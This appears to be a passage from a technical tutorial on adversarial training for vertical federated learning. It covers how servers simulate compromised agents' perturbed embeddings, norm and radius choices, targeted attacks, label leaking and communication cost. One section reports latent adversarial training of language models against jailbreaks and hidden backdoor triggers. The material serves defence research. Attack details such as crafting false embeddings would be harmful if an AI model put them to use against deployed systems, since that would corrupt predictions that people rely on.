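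The server should optimise the chosen blocks together. Two attackers who coordinated their perturbations reduced an undefended four-vehicle model's score to 28.3, compared with 39.0 for two who worked separately. Step 4 optimises the blocks together if the server computes the gradient for all the masked blocks in the same pass. Running PGD on each block separately and adding the results would train the head against the weaker attack.

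With several blocks, the engineers also have to decide whether the attackers share one size limit. In text models, Zhu and colleagues apply a single limit to a whole sentence, while *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) gives each token (a word or part of a word) its own. *TAVAT* (2020) also works token by token, and allows larger perturbations to tokens with larger gradients. Separate limits are the natural choice for compromised agents, because one agent's false message doesn't use up another's allowance. A smaller limit for one agent makes sense only if the server's checks are stricter for that agent, not because its gradient is small. A shared limit fits an attacker on a link only if something restricts the total change.

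### Norms and steps

The choice between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 should depend on what the server checks. If the server rejects entries outside a normal range, ℓ∞ fits, because an attacker can use the whole range in every entry at once. If the server measures the distance between a block and its nearest plausible neighbour, ℓ2 fits, because the total size of the change is limited and the attacker will concentrate it on the entries that matter most. In the example, an ℓ2 attacker changes agent 2's first entry by 0.89ε and its second by 0.45ε, in proportion to the weights.

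The same radius allows much larger changes under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. In a block of 64 entries, an ℓ∞ radius of ε allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 8ε. Cohen and colleagues tried both norms while adapting a language model to classify questions from bank customers, with only 1,000 training examples. Under ℓ∞, accuracy peaked at 72.9% with a radius of 0.0001 and fell to 4.4% at 0.01. Under ℓ2, accuracy was 70.2% at a radius of 1 and collapsed only at 10. Switching norms without changing the radius could easily make the training useless.

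They preferred ℓ∞ partly because of how noise affected the embeddings. They compared sentence embeddings before and after adding typing errors, swapped words and other noise, and found small differences spread evenly over the entries, with no extreme values. The same measurement works for a noisy sensor or an agent that alters its raw data. It does not apply to an agent that writes its own embedding, because such an agent can concentrate the change in any entries it chooses.

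The length of the plain gradient is a poor guide to how far each step should move δ, because it depends on p, which is tiny when the head is very confident. At a score of 10, p is about 0.00005, so plain gradient steps would hardly move δ and the attack would seem to fail. Averaging the loss over a batch of 64 would make each sample's gradient another 64 times smaller. Sign steps avoid both problems because they move each entry by α whatever the gradient's size. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set.

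Sign steps suit an ℓ∞ bound. For an ℓ2 bound, Zhu and colleagues divide the gradient by its length and multiply by α, which preserves the relative sizes of the entries. In a divided network, the server should do this separately for each sample, or a few samples with large gradients will account for most of the step. Tu and colleagues instead used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each entry based on its recent gradients, with 15 steps and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 in their image experiments.

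### Mixing clean and perturbed samples

In principle, the head doesn't need separate training on honest embeddings. The set of allowed perturbations includes δ = 0, so the worst-case loss is never below the clean loss, and making the worst-case loss small enough also lowers the clean loss. Mądry et al. and Cohen et al. both update the weights only on perturbed samples.

In practice the worst-case loss may stay high, especially with a large radius or a small head, and then the head can lose accuracy on the honest embeddings that make up most of its work. Many methods therefore minimise a weighted sum,

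(1 − λ) · L(g(h; θ), y) + λ · L(g(h + m ⊙ δ; θ), y).

Miyato and colleagues give both terms equal weight. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trains GPT-2, a small language model, against ten-step attacks on its token embeddings, using λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. With equal weights, a perturbed sample has more influence on the update because it has a higher loss and so a larger gradient. In the two-agent example with ε = 0.5, p is 0.269 for the perturbed embedding and 0.076 for the honest one. At λ = 0.5 the combined update still makes the head less sensitive to agent 2, but only about a third as much as an update on the perturbed embedding alone.

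Zhu and colleagues save the gradient with respect to the weights at every step of PGD and update the model with the average, so the model learns from the mild early perturbations as well as the final one. This takes almost no extra compute, since the server can calculate the weight gradients in the same backward pass as the gradient for δ. On language tasks, perturbing the training samples raised the loss less after this training than after ordinary PGD training. It is unclear whether this benefit carries over to false blocks from agents, because the average puts less weight on the strongest attack found.

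### Setting the radius when embeddings have no unit

The previous section based ε on what the server's checks would let through. This ε is a distance in the embedding's arbitrary units, so it has to be converted to a setting that means the same thing for every agent and training run. There are two common ways to do this.

One way to limit the perturbation, suited to ℓ∞, is to measure the standard deviation σ_j of each entry j over honest training embeddings and allow that entry to change by up to c·σ_j. The other, suited to ℓ2, is to allow each block a change of length up to c times the block's typical length. The GPT-2 experiments used the ℓ2 method with c between 0.05 and 0.10, and recomputed the average length for each mini-batch.

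A limit based on block length can be too large because the length includes any constant offset. If every entry is near 100 and varies by only 1, a limit of 5% of the length allows changes of about 5 per entry, five times the natural variation. Subtracting the average embedding first avoids this. A limit based on standard deviations fails when an entry hardly varies. The limit for that entry is then close to zero, so training never exposes the head to large changes in it, even though a compromised agent can set it to any value.

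In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) handled quiet entries by setting a minimum size for the scaled perturbation. They compared limits based on standard deviations with unscaled ones in image and text models and found no clear difference. But they tried many radii for each method, which would hide any difference in overall scale, and they tested the models on altered inputs and hidden triggers, not against attackers who could write to the middle layer. A single unscaled radius is harder to justify when the agents' extractors have different architectures and their embeddings have quite different sizes.

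They also clipped the perturbed activations to the batch's minimum and maximum values, to keep the search out of regions that the network never uses. A server can do the same during training if it enforces that range at prediction time. If it doesn't, the clipping only prevents the head from training on part of the attack.

Values of c near 1 or above leave a block with little reliable information about a balanced two-class problem. If an entry has a standard deviation of 1 and the two classes are equally common, their averages can be at most 2 apart, because a wider gap would by itself produce a larger standard deviation. With c = 1, an attacker can therefore move the average embedding of either class to the midpoint between them, which is the counterpart of turning an image grey. Rare classes can be further apart, so they can tolerate larger values of c.

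Two honest embeddings picked at random typically differ by about 1.4 standard deviations in each entry. A radius large enough to cover replayed embeddings would therefore leave the block with little use. Training with c at 0.1 or 0.3 prepares the head for disturbances much smaller than a replay causes, and engineers should describe it as protection against only those smaller disturbances.

The choice of layer also matters. When Cohen and colleagues perturbed a BERT language model's word embeddings, its accuracy was 57.6%, but when they perturbed the first, fifth or tenth layer above them, it was below 7%. They conclude that changes near the input are closer to realistic variation in language. But the same pattern would appear if the perturbation radius suited the embeddings and was too large for the deeper layers. When Casper and colleagues compared layers, they reduced this problem by setting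 each layer's radius to a fixed proportion of its activations' length. They still found perturbation sizes hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

For a defence, it is better to set ε from the threat model and then check whether the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable. Miyato and colleagues chose ε by accuracy on a validation set, which makes sense for improving a text classifier. In a defence, that method would favour a small ε because the validation data contain no attacks.

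### Frozen or jointly trained extractors

Engineers can first train the whole system normally, then freeze the extractors and run the adversarial loop on the head alone. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* describes this approach, with 100 epochs of ordinary joint training followed by the same frozen extractors for every defence, which makes the comparison fair. Freezing the extractors also lets the server store the embeddings once and finish training without the agents. Because the scale of the embeddings can't change, ε stays the same size relative to them.

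However, a frozen extractor limits what the head can learn. If agent 1's embedding contains almost no information about the label, no choice of head weights can keep the prediction accurate when agent 2 sends a corrupted embedding. Joint training can push the honest agents' extractors to supply evidence that the normally trained system got from only one agent.

Joint training needs few changes to the procedure. In step 8, the server also sends each agent its gradient, as in ordinary training, but computes it at the perturbed embedding. Because δ is a constant, the agents' calculations stay the same whether or not the server perturbs the embedding, so it doesn't need to tell them.

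But joint training can make an attack with a fixed ε ineffective. In the example with ε = 0.5, the server returns the gradient −0.269 · (2, −1) to agent 2, so gradient descent moves the embedding in the direction (2, −1). This raises the score, and over many samples, such updates can enlarge the embeddings. If both extractors learn to multiply their outputs by ten, the embeddings become (10, 0) and (10, 5), and the same head gives a score of 25. An attack with ε = 0.5 still lowers the score by 1.5, to 23.5, but the radius needed to flip the prediction has grown from 0.83 to 8.3.

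The system appears ten times as robust, but its embeddings separate the classes no better than before. An attacker who could change an entry by half its usual size can now change it by 5, which lowers the score by 15 and leaves 10, the same proportion of the score as before. Training has reduced the loss by making the simulated attack irrelevant, and a test with the same fixed ε would not reveal this.

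Miyato and colleagues identified this problem in text models, noting that a network could make bounded perturbations insignificant simply by learning very large embeddings. Their remedy was to normalise. If v_k is the embedding of word k and f_k is how often that word occurs in the training data, they replace it with

v̄_k = (v_k − E(v)) / √Var(v),

where E(v) = Σ_k f_k v_k and Var(v) = Σ_k f_k (v_k − E(v))². The calculation applies to each entry separately, so every entry has mean zero and variance one over the training text. They add the perturbation after this step. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator by ten, and v̄_k stays the same.

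In a divided network, the server can do the same with the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of each entry over the training samples:

h̄_j = (h_j − μ_j) / σ_j.

The server then runs the algorithm on the normalised representation h̄ instead of h, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations for every entry of every agent. A normalised block of d entries has a typical length of √d. For 64 entries, that length is 8, and an ℓ2 radius of 10% of it is 0.8. The server has to update the means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j as the extractors change during training. It should keep them constant after training, because otherwise a compromised agent could send extreme values in some samples to distort how its block is normalised in other samples.

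Recalculating the radius from the current size of the embeddings, as in the GPT-2 experiments, has much the same effect, because the attack grows along with them. A third option is to normalise each embedding separately. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that word embeddings vary in length between words and between models, that they vary more in larger models, and that this variation makes adversarial training unstable. Perturbing normalised embeddings improved the results, most of all for the larger models. For agents, the length of an honest block may contain information, such as how strongly a sensor responded. Normalising each block separately removes that information, whereas the other two options keep it.

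Some methods omit this step. Zhu and colleagues deliberately leave the embeddings unnormalised while training all the weights, including the embeddings. They only fine-tune a pre-trained model, which probably leaves the embeddings less room to grow. The theoretical model in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) likewise combines a trainable embedding layer with a fixed ℓ2 radius. Anyone who uses this arrangement in a system of agents should record the typical length of each block throughout training. If the lengths rise while ε stays the same, some of the apparent gain in robustness is only a change of scale.

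## Choosing between targeted and untargeted perturbations

The training loop described above raises the loss on the true label, so it simulates an attacker who accepts any wrong answer. Many real attackers want a particular one. Yao and colleagues give the example of a lending model, where an attacker wants the answer "lend" for a customer who doesn't qualify. A rival trying to make the lender's model useless would accept any error. The server can switch between simulating these two attackers by changing one label and one sign.

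### The two inner problems

The untargeted attack is the inner problem from the previous section,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h + m ⊙ δ; θ), y).

The targeted attack picks a wrong label t and solves

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h + m ⊙ δ; θ), t).

With sign steps, one round of the search is

untargeted: δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(g(h + m ⊙ δ; θ), y)) )

targeted: δ ← Π( δ − α · sign(∇_δ L(g(h + m ⊙ δ; θ), t)) ).

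The perturbation step increases the loss on the true label y when the sign is plus, and decreases the loss on the target t when the sign is minus. In both cases the server then updates the head on y. The target is used only to find the perturbation, because updating on t would teach the head to predict the attacker's target.

A fixed target class t needs an exception for samples whose true class is t, because lowering the loss on t makes those samples easier to classify. An attacker has no reason to alter them, and Yao and colleagues' targeted attacker corrupts only samples that the model would otherwise assign to another class. The server can leave samples of class t unperturbed or use the untargeted attack on them.

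### How the gradients differ

The head's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for the label y. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y is a list with a one for class y and zeros elsewhere. The untargeted attack is therefore meant to move the logits in the direction p − e_y, and the targeted attack, with target class t, in the direction −(p − e_t) = e_t − p. Both attacks use the chain rule to carry these directions back through the head to the embedding.

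Suppose a head with three classes gives probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the first class is correct. The untargeted direction is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02), which favours the second class, already the runner-up. A targeted attack on the third class has the direction (−0.90, −0.08, 0.98), which pushes the runner-up down. In general,

p − e_y = Σ_(k≠y) p_k · (e_k − e_y),

so the untargeted attack mixes pushes towards all the wrong classes, weighting each by its current probability.

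The lengths of the two directions also change differently during an attack. When the head gives the correct class nearly all the probability, the untargeted direction, p − e_y, has a length close to zero. Its length grows as the attack succeeds, reaching √2 if one wrong class takes all the probability. The targeted direction starts with a length near √2 and shrinks to zero as p_t approaches 1. This is because the targeted attack minimizes −log p_t, which cannot fall below zero, while the untargeted attack maximizes −log p_y, which has no upper limit.

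The two-agent example from the previous section shows the effect. The honest score is 2.5, and agent 2's weights are (2, −1). The table tracks an attack on agent 2's block that starts from zero and takes plain gradient steps of size 0.2 without projection.

| Steps | Untargeted: score | Untargeted: distance moved | Targeted: score | Targeted: distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
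| 10 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 |
| 30 | −14.1 | 7.4 | −3.3 | 2.6 |

The targeted attack flips the prediction at the fourth step and then slows down. The untargeted attack takes fifteen steps to flip it but barely slows down afterward.

Sign steps hide this difference, and projection limits what remains. Without projection, the distance depends on the number and size of the steps. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* reports separate settings for targeted and untargeted training, both without projection. On the four-agent dataset, targeted training took 50 steps of 0.1 and untargeted training took 10 steps of 0.1. On the ten-agent dataset, both took 30 steps, of size 0.5 for targeted training and 0.1 for untargeted training. The number of steps times the step size was five times larger for targeted training on both datasets, so comparing the trained heads would not separate the effect of the label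 from that of the distance.

The fading comes from the loss formula, so an untargeted attack can have it too. An attack that minimises −log(1 − p_y) pushes the true class's logit down at a rate of p_y, compared with 1 − p_y for ordinary untargeted ascent. The push is therefore strong while the head is confident in the true class and weakens once the attack has succeeded.

### With two classes, the directions coincide

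If y and t are the only classes, then p_y + p_t = 1. Listing the true class first,

p − e_y = p_t · (−1, 1) and e_t − p = p_y · (−1, 1).

The two attacks step in the same direction and differ only in step size. They produce the same perturbation from the same starting point if each step uses the sign of the gradient or normalises the gradient.

Many VFL tasks have two classes, such as whether a company will go bankrupt or whether a user will click on an advertisement. In these tasks, the choice between targeted and untargeted perturbations only affects which samples the server perturbs. Untargeted training prepares the head for errors in both directions. In a lending task, training with the fixed target "lend" perturbs only the applicants whom the lender should refuse. This makes sense if fraudulent loans are the only concern, but it leaves the head unprepared for an agent that wants good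 customers refused.

### Choosing a target among many classes

With K classes, there are K(K − 1) combinations of a true class and a wrong answer. Ten classes give 90 combinations, and training against one fixed target covers nine of them. The defender therefore has to guess which label the attacker wants, which is easy for a lender but much harder for a system that labels photographs. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* avoids this problem by giving its targeted defence the attacker's target label. On the dataset with five classes, a defender guessing at random would pick the right target one time in five.

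Drawing a random wrong class for each sample removes the need to guess a target, but divides the training among many targets. With 1,000 classes, a sample that the server uses 100 times is paired with at most about a tenth of its possible targets. Many of those targets will also be too far away for any perturbation within the radius to reach, and the head learns little from a failed attack.

The server can instead target the wrong class with the highest probability, which Wang and Zhang (2018) call the most confusing class in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a network trained on one-step untargeted perturbations. Its accuracy was 55.8% under a one-step untargeted attack, 55.4% under an attack targeting the most confusing class, and 75.5% under an attack targeting the least likely class. They suggest that a slight change can rarely turn an image into a class that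 looks very different.

Training on the weak attack also produced less robust networks. Against a seven-step untargeted attack, networks trained with a random start scored 46.4% after untargeted training, 46.8% after training on the most confusing class and 34.1% after training on the least likely class. The first two results are close because the most confusing class usually dominates the untargeted gradient. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise reports that one-step perturbations built from the true label do more damage than those aimed at random or least likely classes, and uses the true label for that reason.

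Training on random targets does seem to help against attacks that use random targets. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Wang and Zhang compared their network with an earlier one that had trained on random targets. Under a 100-step attack with random targets, the earlier network scored 41.7% and theirs scored 26.6%. Under a 100-step untargeted attack, the two scored about the same, at 7.3% and 7.4%. The earlier network had also used about ten times as much computation, so the random targets may explain only part of its advantage.

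Any successful targeted attack is also an error, so a head that resists every perturbation within ε resists the targeted ones too. Untargeted training rarely achieves this in practice, and the search keeps finding the easiest error for each sample. It may therefore do little to prevent a less likely error that would be much more harmful. In the traffic game described earlier, aiming at the actions the victim rated worst did far more damage than aiming at any other action. A sensible default is to use untargeted perturbations for most samples and targeted ones for the rest, aimed at the most harmful errors.

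### Object detection needs both

In the object detection systems that Tu and colleagues attacked, the receiving vehicle or drone outputs many candidate boxes, each with a score for every class of object and a score for "background", meaning that the box is empty. An attacker can benefit from making the model miss a real object or detect one that isn't there.

Their attack combines an untargeted loss for boxes that contain an object with a targeted loss for background boxes. The untargeted loss lowers the score of the class that the model originally chose. It also reduces the overlap with the original box, so any detection that survives is in the wrong place. The targeted loss raises the score of the object class that is already most likely, because pushing a background box towards all object classes at once could leave each of them too weak to count as a detection. An attacker may not know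 the true labels, so the attack uses the model's unperturbed output as its reference. The model still learns from the true classes and boxes when it trains against these perturbations.

This attack did more damage than raising the training loss. With two vehicles, average precision fell to 7.6 under the combined loss and to 20.8 under the training loss. With four vehicles, it fell to 52.3 and 63.8. Tu and colleagues trace the difference to the last stage of detection, which keeps only the highest-scoring of any overlapping boxes. An attack should therefore concentrate on boxes with high scores. The loss −log(1 − σ), where σ is the score to suppress, has a gradient of size 10 at σ = 0.9 and 1.1 at σ = 0.1. The gradient of the training loss, −log σ, has size 1.1 at σ = 0.9 and 10 at σ = 0.1, so raising that loss mostly targets boxes that the system will discard.

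The same applies to any head whose outputs go through a further rule. If a lender approves loans only above a probability of 0.8, an attack that aims only to cross 0.5 is the wrong one to train against.

### Label leaking

An untargeted perturbation depends on the true label, and a network can learn to infer the label from it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) named this effect label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, after observing it in an ImageNet classifier trained with one-step perturbations. The classifier's accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and between 86% and 89% on images perturbed by the same one-step method. They attributed the effect to the simplicity of the method, which changes images in regular ways that the network can learn to recognise.

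In the two-agent example with a linear head, a one-step attack on agent 2 adds (−ε, ε) to every positive sample and (ε, −ε) to every negative one. A larger head that learned to spot these two patterns could answer correctly without using the rest of the embedding. Such patterns may be easier to spot in embeddings than in pixels. If an extractor ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, many entries in an honest embedding are exactly zero, so a value of ε or −ε in one of them is easy to detect. A real attacker who computes the perturbation in another way does not produce these patterns, and the head loses its apparent robustness.

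Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks and with attacks that don't use the true label. When they trained and tested with the least likely class as the target, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72% to 73% on perturbed ones, with no sign of leaking. Another remedy, replacing the true label with the class the network predicts, did badly in training. The resulting network scored 43.2% under a small one-step attack, compared with 40.7% for a network with no adversarial training and 73.0% for one trained on random targets.

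Later experiments have supported the first half of that finding more than the second. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, saw label leaking even when they built the training perturbations without the true labels. They measured how the gradient changes along the path of a one-step attack. In the trained networks, the gradient at a slightly perturbed image could point against the gradient at the clean image, so a larger step in the original direction lowered the loss. On this account, the network can resist a one-step attack without decoding a label, by bending the loss surface so that the step doesn't raise the loss.

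Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 results show how complete the illusion can be. All six networks in the table were trained on one-step perturbations, and both test attacks were untargeted.

| Perturbation in training | Random start | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
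| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

Without a random start, training on the least likely class failed as completely as untargeted training, possibly because the least likely class depends on the true one. If the network gives "truck" the lowest probability for most animals, a push towards "truck" suggests an animal. A random target reveals less about the true class, since it rules out only one class. But with two classes, the target is always the opposite of the true label, so a targeted perturbation reveals as much as an untargeted one. The lender who perturbs only the applicants it should refuse has the same problem, because the head could learn that any perturbation means "refuse".

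*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports that in a one-step training run with this failure, the attack moved most of the misclassified images to their true class, so it lowered the loss it was meant to raise. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that networks that fail this way rely on a few large weights in their early layers, which protect only against one-step attacks. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers cut accuracy under a one-step attack by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD only to 2.65%. In a split network, the perturbation enters at the head, so such shortcuts are most likely to form in the head's first layers, although these experiments perturbed images rather than intermediate representations.

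A multi-step attack protects against leaking because it recomputes the gradient at the perturbed embedding on each step. If the head has learned to treat a pattern as harmless, that pattern no longer raises the loss, and the next step changes it. A one-step attack computes the gradient only once, so it can't make this correction. A random start helps by making the pattern less regular, but it isn't always enough. Wang and Zhang still saw severe leaking in one-step training at larger radii and switched to two steps on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues also drew a different ε for each sample, after finding that a network trained at a single ε became robust only at that value.

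Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, go further and generate perturbations without labels. They argue that targeted and untargeted perturbations both typically leak label information, and build theirs from the relations between samples in a middle layer. This is probably unnecessary for a server that already runs PGD with several steps and a random start. The server should still compare accuracy on perturbed and honest embeddings throughout training, because higher accuracy on the perturbed ones is a clear sign of leaking.

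### Latent adversarial training of language models

Researchers have compared targeted and untargeted perturbations of middle layers most directly in large language models, where the method is called latent adversarial training. These models are not distributed and no outsider writes to their inner layers, so the perturbation stands in for unknown prompts that might cause bad behaviour. Casper and colleagues used untargeted perturbations because they wanted to protect against failures that developers hadn't foreseen, and so had no specific wrong output to target. This improved robustness to hidden triggers and new kinds of attack without any examples of either, but they also report cases in which robustness techniques made a model more vulnerable to new failures.

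Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted attack. They had a harmful answer and a refusal for each harmful request, and the attack made the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. They compared this with an untargeted attack that only made the refusal less likely. Untargeted training harmed general performance less, and the resulting models were about as robust, or slightly less so, under most attacks. They were much less robust when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer or searched automatically for a harmful suffix to the prompt. Targeted training also removed backdoors from five models without knowledge of the triggers, but it needed examples of roughly the behaviour the triggers produced. These results support using a targeted attack to train a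 server's head when the engineers know which wrong answer they fear.

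## What the training costs across machines

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass. In a divided network, the overhead also depends on where the perturbation enters. If training perturbs the agents' raw data, every step passes through the agents, the server and the agents again. If it perturbs the received embeddings, as in the training loop above, all T steps run on the server.

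### Round trips and passes

Suppose four agents each send 60 numbers per sample, in batches of 64, with 4 bytes per number. The embeddings for one batch take 4 × 60 × 64 × 4 = 61,440 bytes. The gradients that the server returns are the same size, so one round trip carries 122,880 bytes.

Let η_i be a change to agent i's raw data x_i. One PGD step on the raw data goes like this:

1. Each agent computes f_i(x_i + η_i) and sends it to the server.
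2. The server runs the head forwards and backwards and returns ∂L/∂h_i to each agent.
3. Each agent carries that gradient back through its extractor, moves η_i in the direction that raises the loss, and projects it into the allowed set.

With T = 50, this adds fifty round trips, or about 6.1 MB per batch. PGD on the embeddings adds none.

| Cost per batch, T = 50 | Ordinary training | PGD on embeddings | PGD on raw data |
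|---|---|---|---|
| Round trips | 1 | 1 | 51 |
| Bytes sent | 122,880 | 122,880 | 6,266,880 |
| Passes through the extractors | 1 | 1 | 51 |
| Passes through the head | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| Waiting time at 100 ms per round trip | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 5.1 s |

The waiting time may matter more than the amount of data sent. A dataset of 50,000 samples has 782 batches of this size, so one pass over it includes 78 seconds of waiting in ordinary training and 66 minutes with PGD on raw data. Perturbing only one agent's data per sample would cut the extra traffic to a quarter, about 1.5 MB per batch, but the fifty round trips would still have to run one after another.

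PGD on embeddings still requires the server to run fifty extra forward and backward passes through the head. If the head does 5% of the network's computation, these passes add about 2.5 times the computation of an ordinary training step, whereas fifty passes through the whole network add about 50 times. Both figures are slightly too high, because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights. Cutting the network at a later layer reduces the computation needed to train the head, but it moves more of the ordinary computation to the agents.

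These savings assume that the server can read the embeddings. In some VFL systems, the server computes on encrypted embeddings without decrypting them, so each PGD step would also have to run under encryption.

### What the cheaper choice gives up

PGD on embeddings doesn't make the feature extractors robust to altered raw data. Even in joint training, the extractors process only clean data, and the objective doesn't prevent a small change in an image from shifting its embedding by more than ε.

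This gap matters when an honest agent receives manipulated data. For example, someone could put a misleading sticker on a road sign, and an honest vehicle would photograph it and send the resulting embedding. Hardening the extractor would help in this case, but not against a compromised agent that bypasses the extractor.

PGD on raw data may also help an attacker who is already an agent, because it gives each agent 51 gradients per batch instead of one. Liu and Jiang's attack, described earlier, uses such gradients. This gives engineers who don't trust their agents a second reason to keep the search on the server.

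### DecVFAL: reusing old gradients

For engineers who need hardened extractors, *Accelerated Vertical Federated Adversarial Learning Through Decoupling Layer-Wise Dependencies* introduces DecVFAL, a faster method. It places the adversarial updates in the agents' extractors, so it perturbs the raw data, and the embeddings change only as a result.

The method relies on the chain rule. The gradient with respect to agent i's raw data is J_iᵀ p_i, where J_i holds the derivatives of the extractor's outputs with respect to its inputs and p_i = ∂L/∂h_i comes from the server. The agent can compute J_i alone, so it needs the server only for p_i. DecVFAL separates the two calculations:

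1. The agents and the server make one full exchange, which gives each agent its p_i.
2. Each agent keeps p_i and takes several steps on its own data, recomputing J_i each time. The paper names these lazy sequential propagations, and p_i is a delayed gradient because it belongs to an earlier embedding.
3. The agents send their new embeddings, and the server supplies a fresh p_i.

If the agents took five steps per exchange, fifty steps would need ten round trips, and the extra traffic would fall from 6.1 MB to 1.2 MB per batch.

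The drawback is that p_i becomes less accurate as the embedding moves. In the two-agent example with a linear head, the delay would not weaken an attack that uses sign steps, because agent 2's gradient always points along (−2, 1) and only its length changes. In a deeper head the direction can change too, so taking too many steps on an old gradient would produce a weaker attack than the engineers intended to train against.

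DecVFAL also calculates the delayed gradients faster by using parallel backpropagation. Ordinarily, each part of the network waits for the gradient from the part above it, but here the parts work at the same time on gradients from earlier rounds. If three parts each need one second, an ordinary backward pass takes three seconds. In parallel, they can finish a round every second, but the gradient that reaches the lowest part is two rounds old.

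The paper proves that training converges despite the old gradients, at a rate of O(1/√K), where K is the number of iterations. This is the same rate as standard VFL, and it means that halving the bound on the error takes four times as many iterations. The proof doesn't bound how much an attacker can do to the finished network. In the experiments, DecVFAL ran about 3 to 10 times faster, with robustness that the paper describes as competitive.

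### CE-VFAL: sending losses instead of gradients

*CE-VFAL* (Man, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the traffic further. It also keeps most of the adversarial steps inside the agents' models, so the attack again acts on the raw data. When an agent needs information from the server, the exchange carries differences in loss between original and perturbed embeddings. These perturbed embeddings are for estimating a gradient, which is not the purpose of δ in embedding-level training.

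This kind of estimate is known as zero-order, because it uses values of the loss and no derivatives. A common form is

ĝ = (1/q) Σ_k [ (L(h_i + s·u_k) − L(h_i)) / s ] · u_k,

where u_1 to u_q are random directions and s is a small step. Each term measures how steeply the loss rises in one direction, and the average approximates the gradient. The idea is easy to see in the two-agent example, using the score in place of the loss. Raising agent 2's first entry by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, a slope of 2. Raising the second entry by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, a slope of −1. The two measurements recover the full gradient, (2, −1).

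Finding the exact gradient for an embedding of 60 numbers would take 60 such measurements, and sending 60 loss differences takes as many bytes as sending the gradient, so the method saves traffic only if it uses fewer. Ten differences per sample would cut the server's reply to one agent from 15,360 bytes per batch to 2,560. But with ten random directions drawn from a normal distribution, the typical error in ĝ is about 2.5 times the length of the true gradient. Averaging over many steps removes some of this noise. The saving also depends on how the perturbed embeddings reach the server. If the agent had to upload all ten, this would add more traffic than the shorter reply saves. With a shared random seed, the server could generate the directions itself.

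In *A Unified Solution for Privacy and Communication Efficiency in Vertical Federated Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for VFL without adversarial training, where zero-order methods conceal the model's internals but converge more slowly and need more rounds. Man and colleagues prove that CE-VFAL converges at a sublinear rate despite its approximation errors, and report significantly less communication with robust performance. A sublinear rate is a fairly weak guarantee, since the term covers O(1/√K) and much slower rates.

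### Training one module at a time

Memory can limit training as much as bandwidth does. PGD on raw data requires the training device to hold the layers, their activations and their gradients, and to go through them again at every step. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and its successor, *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reduce this load by cutting the network into consecutive modules and perturbing the features that pass between them.

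Both methods belong to horizontal federated learning, so every device has whole samples with their labels. They are designed for an attacker who alters pixels. They perturb features as a way to train the model, and their setting doesn't include an attacker who submits false features directly.

In each round of FADE, a participating device does the following:

1. It picks a module m at random and downloads it, along with a small auxiliary layer that predicts the label from the module's output.
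2. It runs its data through the earlier layers to produce z_(m−1), the features that enter the module.
3. It runs PGD on z_(m−1) to raise the auxiliary layer's loss, and trains the module on the result.
4. It uploads the module, and the server averages each layer over the devices that trained it.

A device with more memory can use larger modules or train the whole network. On CIFAR-10, with 100 devices and an 11-layer network, training the whole network adversarially on every device gave 64.7% clean accuracy and 33.3% robust accuracy against ten-step PGD at a pixel radius of 8/255. When only 20% of the devices trained adversarially and the rest trained normally, robust accuracy fell to 19.2%. When the other 80% used FADE instead, robust accuracy was 32.2% with two modules and 29.3% with four.

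In *FADE*, splitting the network into two modules reduced the memory requirement by more than 40%, and splitting it into four reduced it by more than 70%. These figures leave out activations because *FADE* measures memory by the number of parameters a device loads. *FedProphet* counts parameters, gradients, optimiser data and activations. By that measure, a 16-layer network for CIFAR-10 needs 302 MB, and splitting it into seven modules brings this under a 60 MB limit.

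FedProphet trains the modules in order, freezing each one before starting the next. With an even mix of devices, total training time fell by a factor of 2.4 on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on Caltech-256, which has larger photographs. With more weak devices, the factors were 1.9 and 7.7. The baseline was whole-network training on devices that have too little memory for the network and must keep swapping parts of it to and from storage, so such gains are unlikely on a server with plenty of memory. The times also include only computation and storage access, not communication. FedProphet allows up to 500 communication rounds for each of its seven modules, compared with 500 in total for whole-network training, so a slow connection could use up part of the saving.

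### From one module to the whole network

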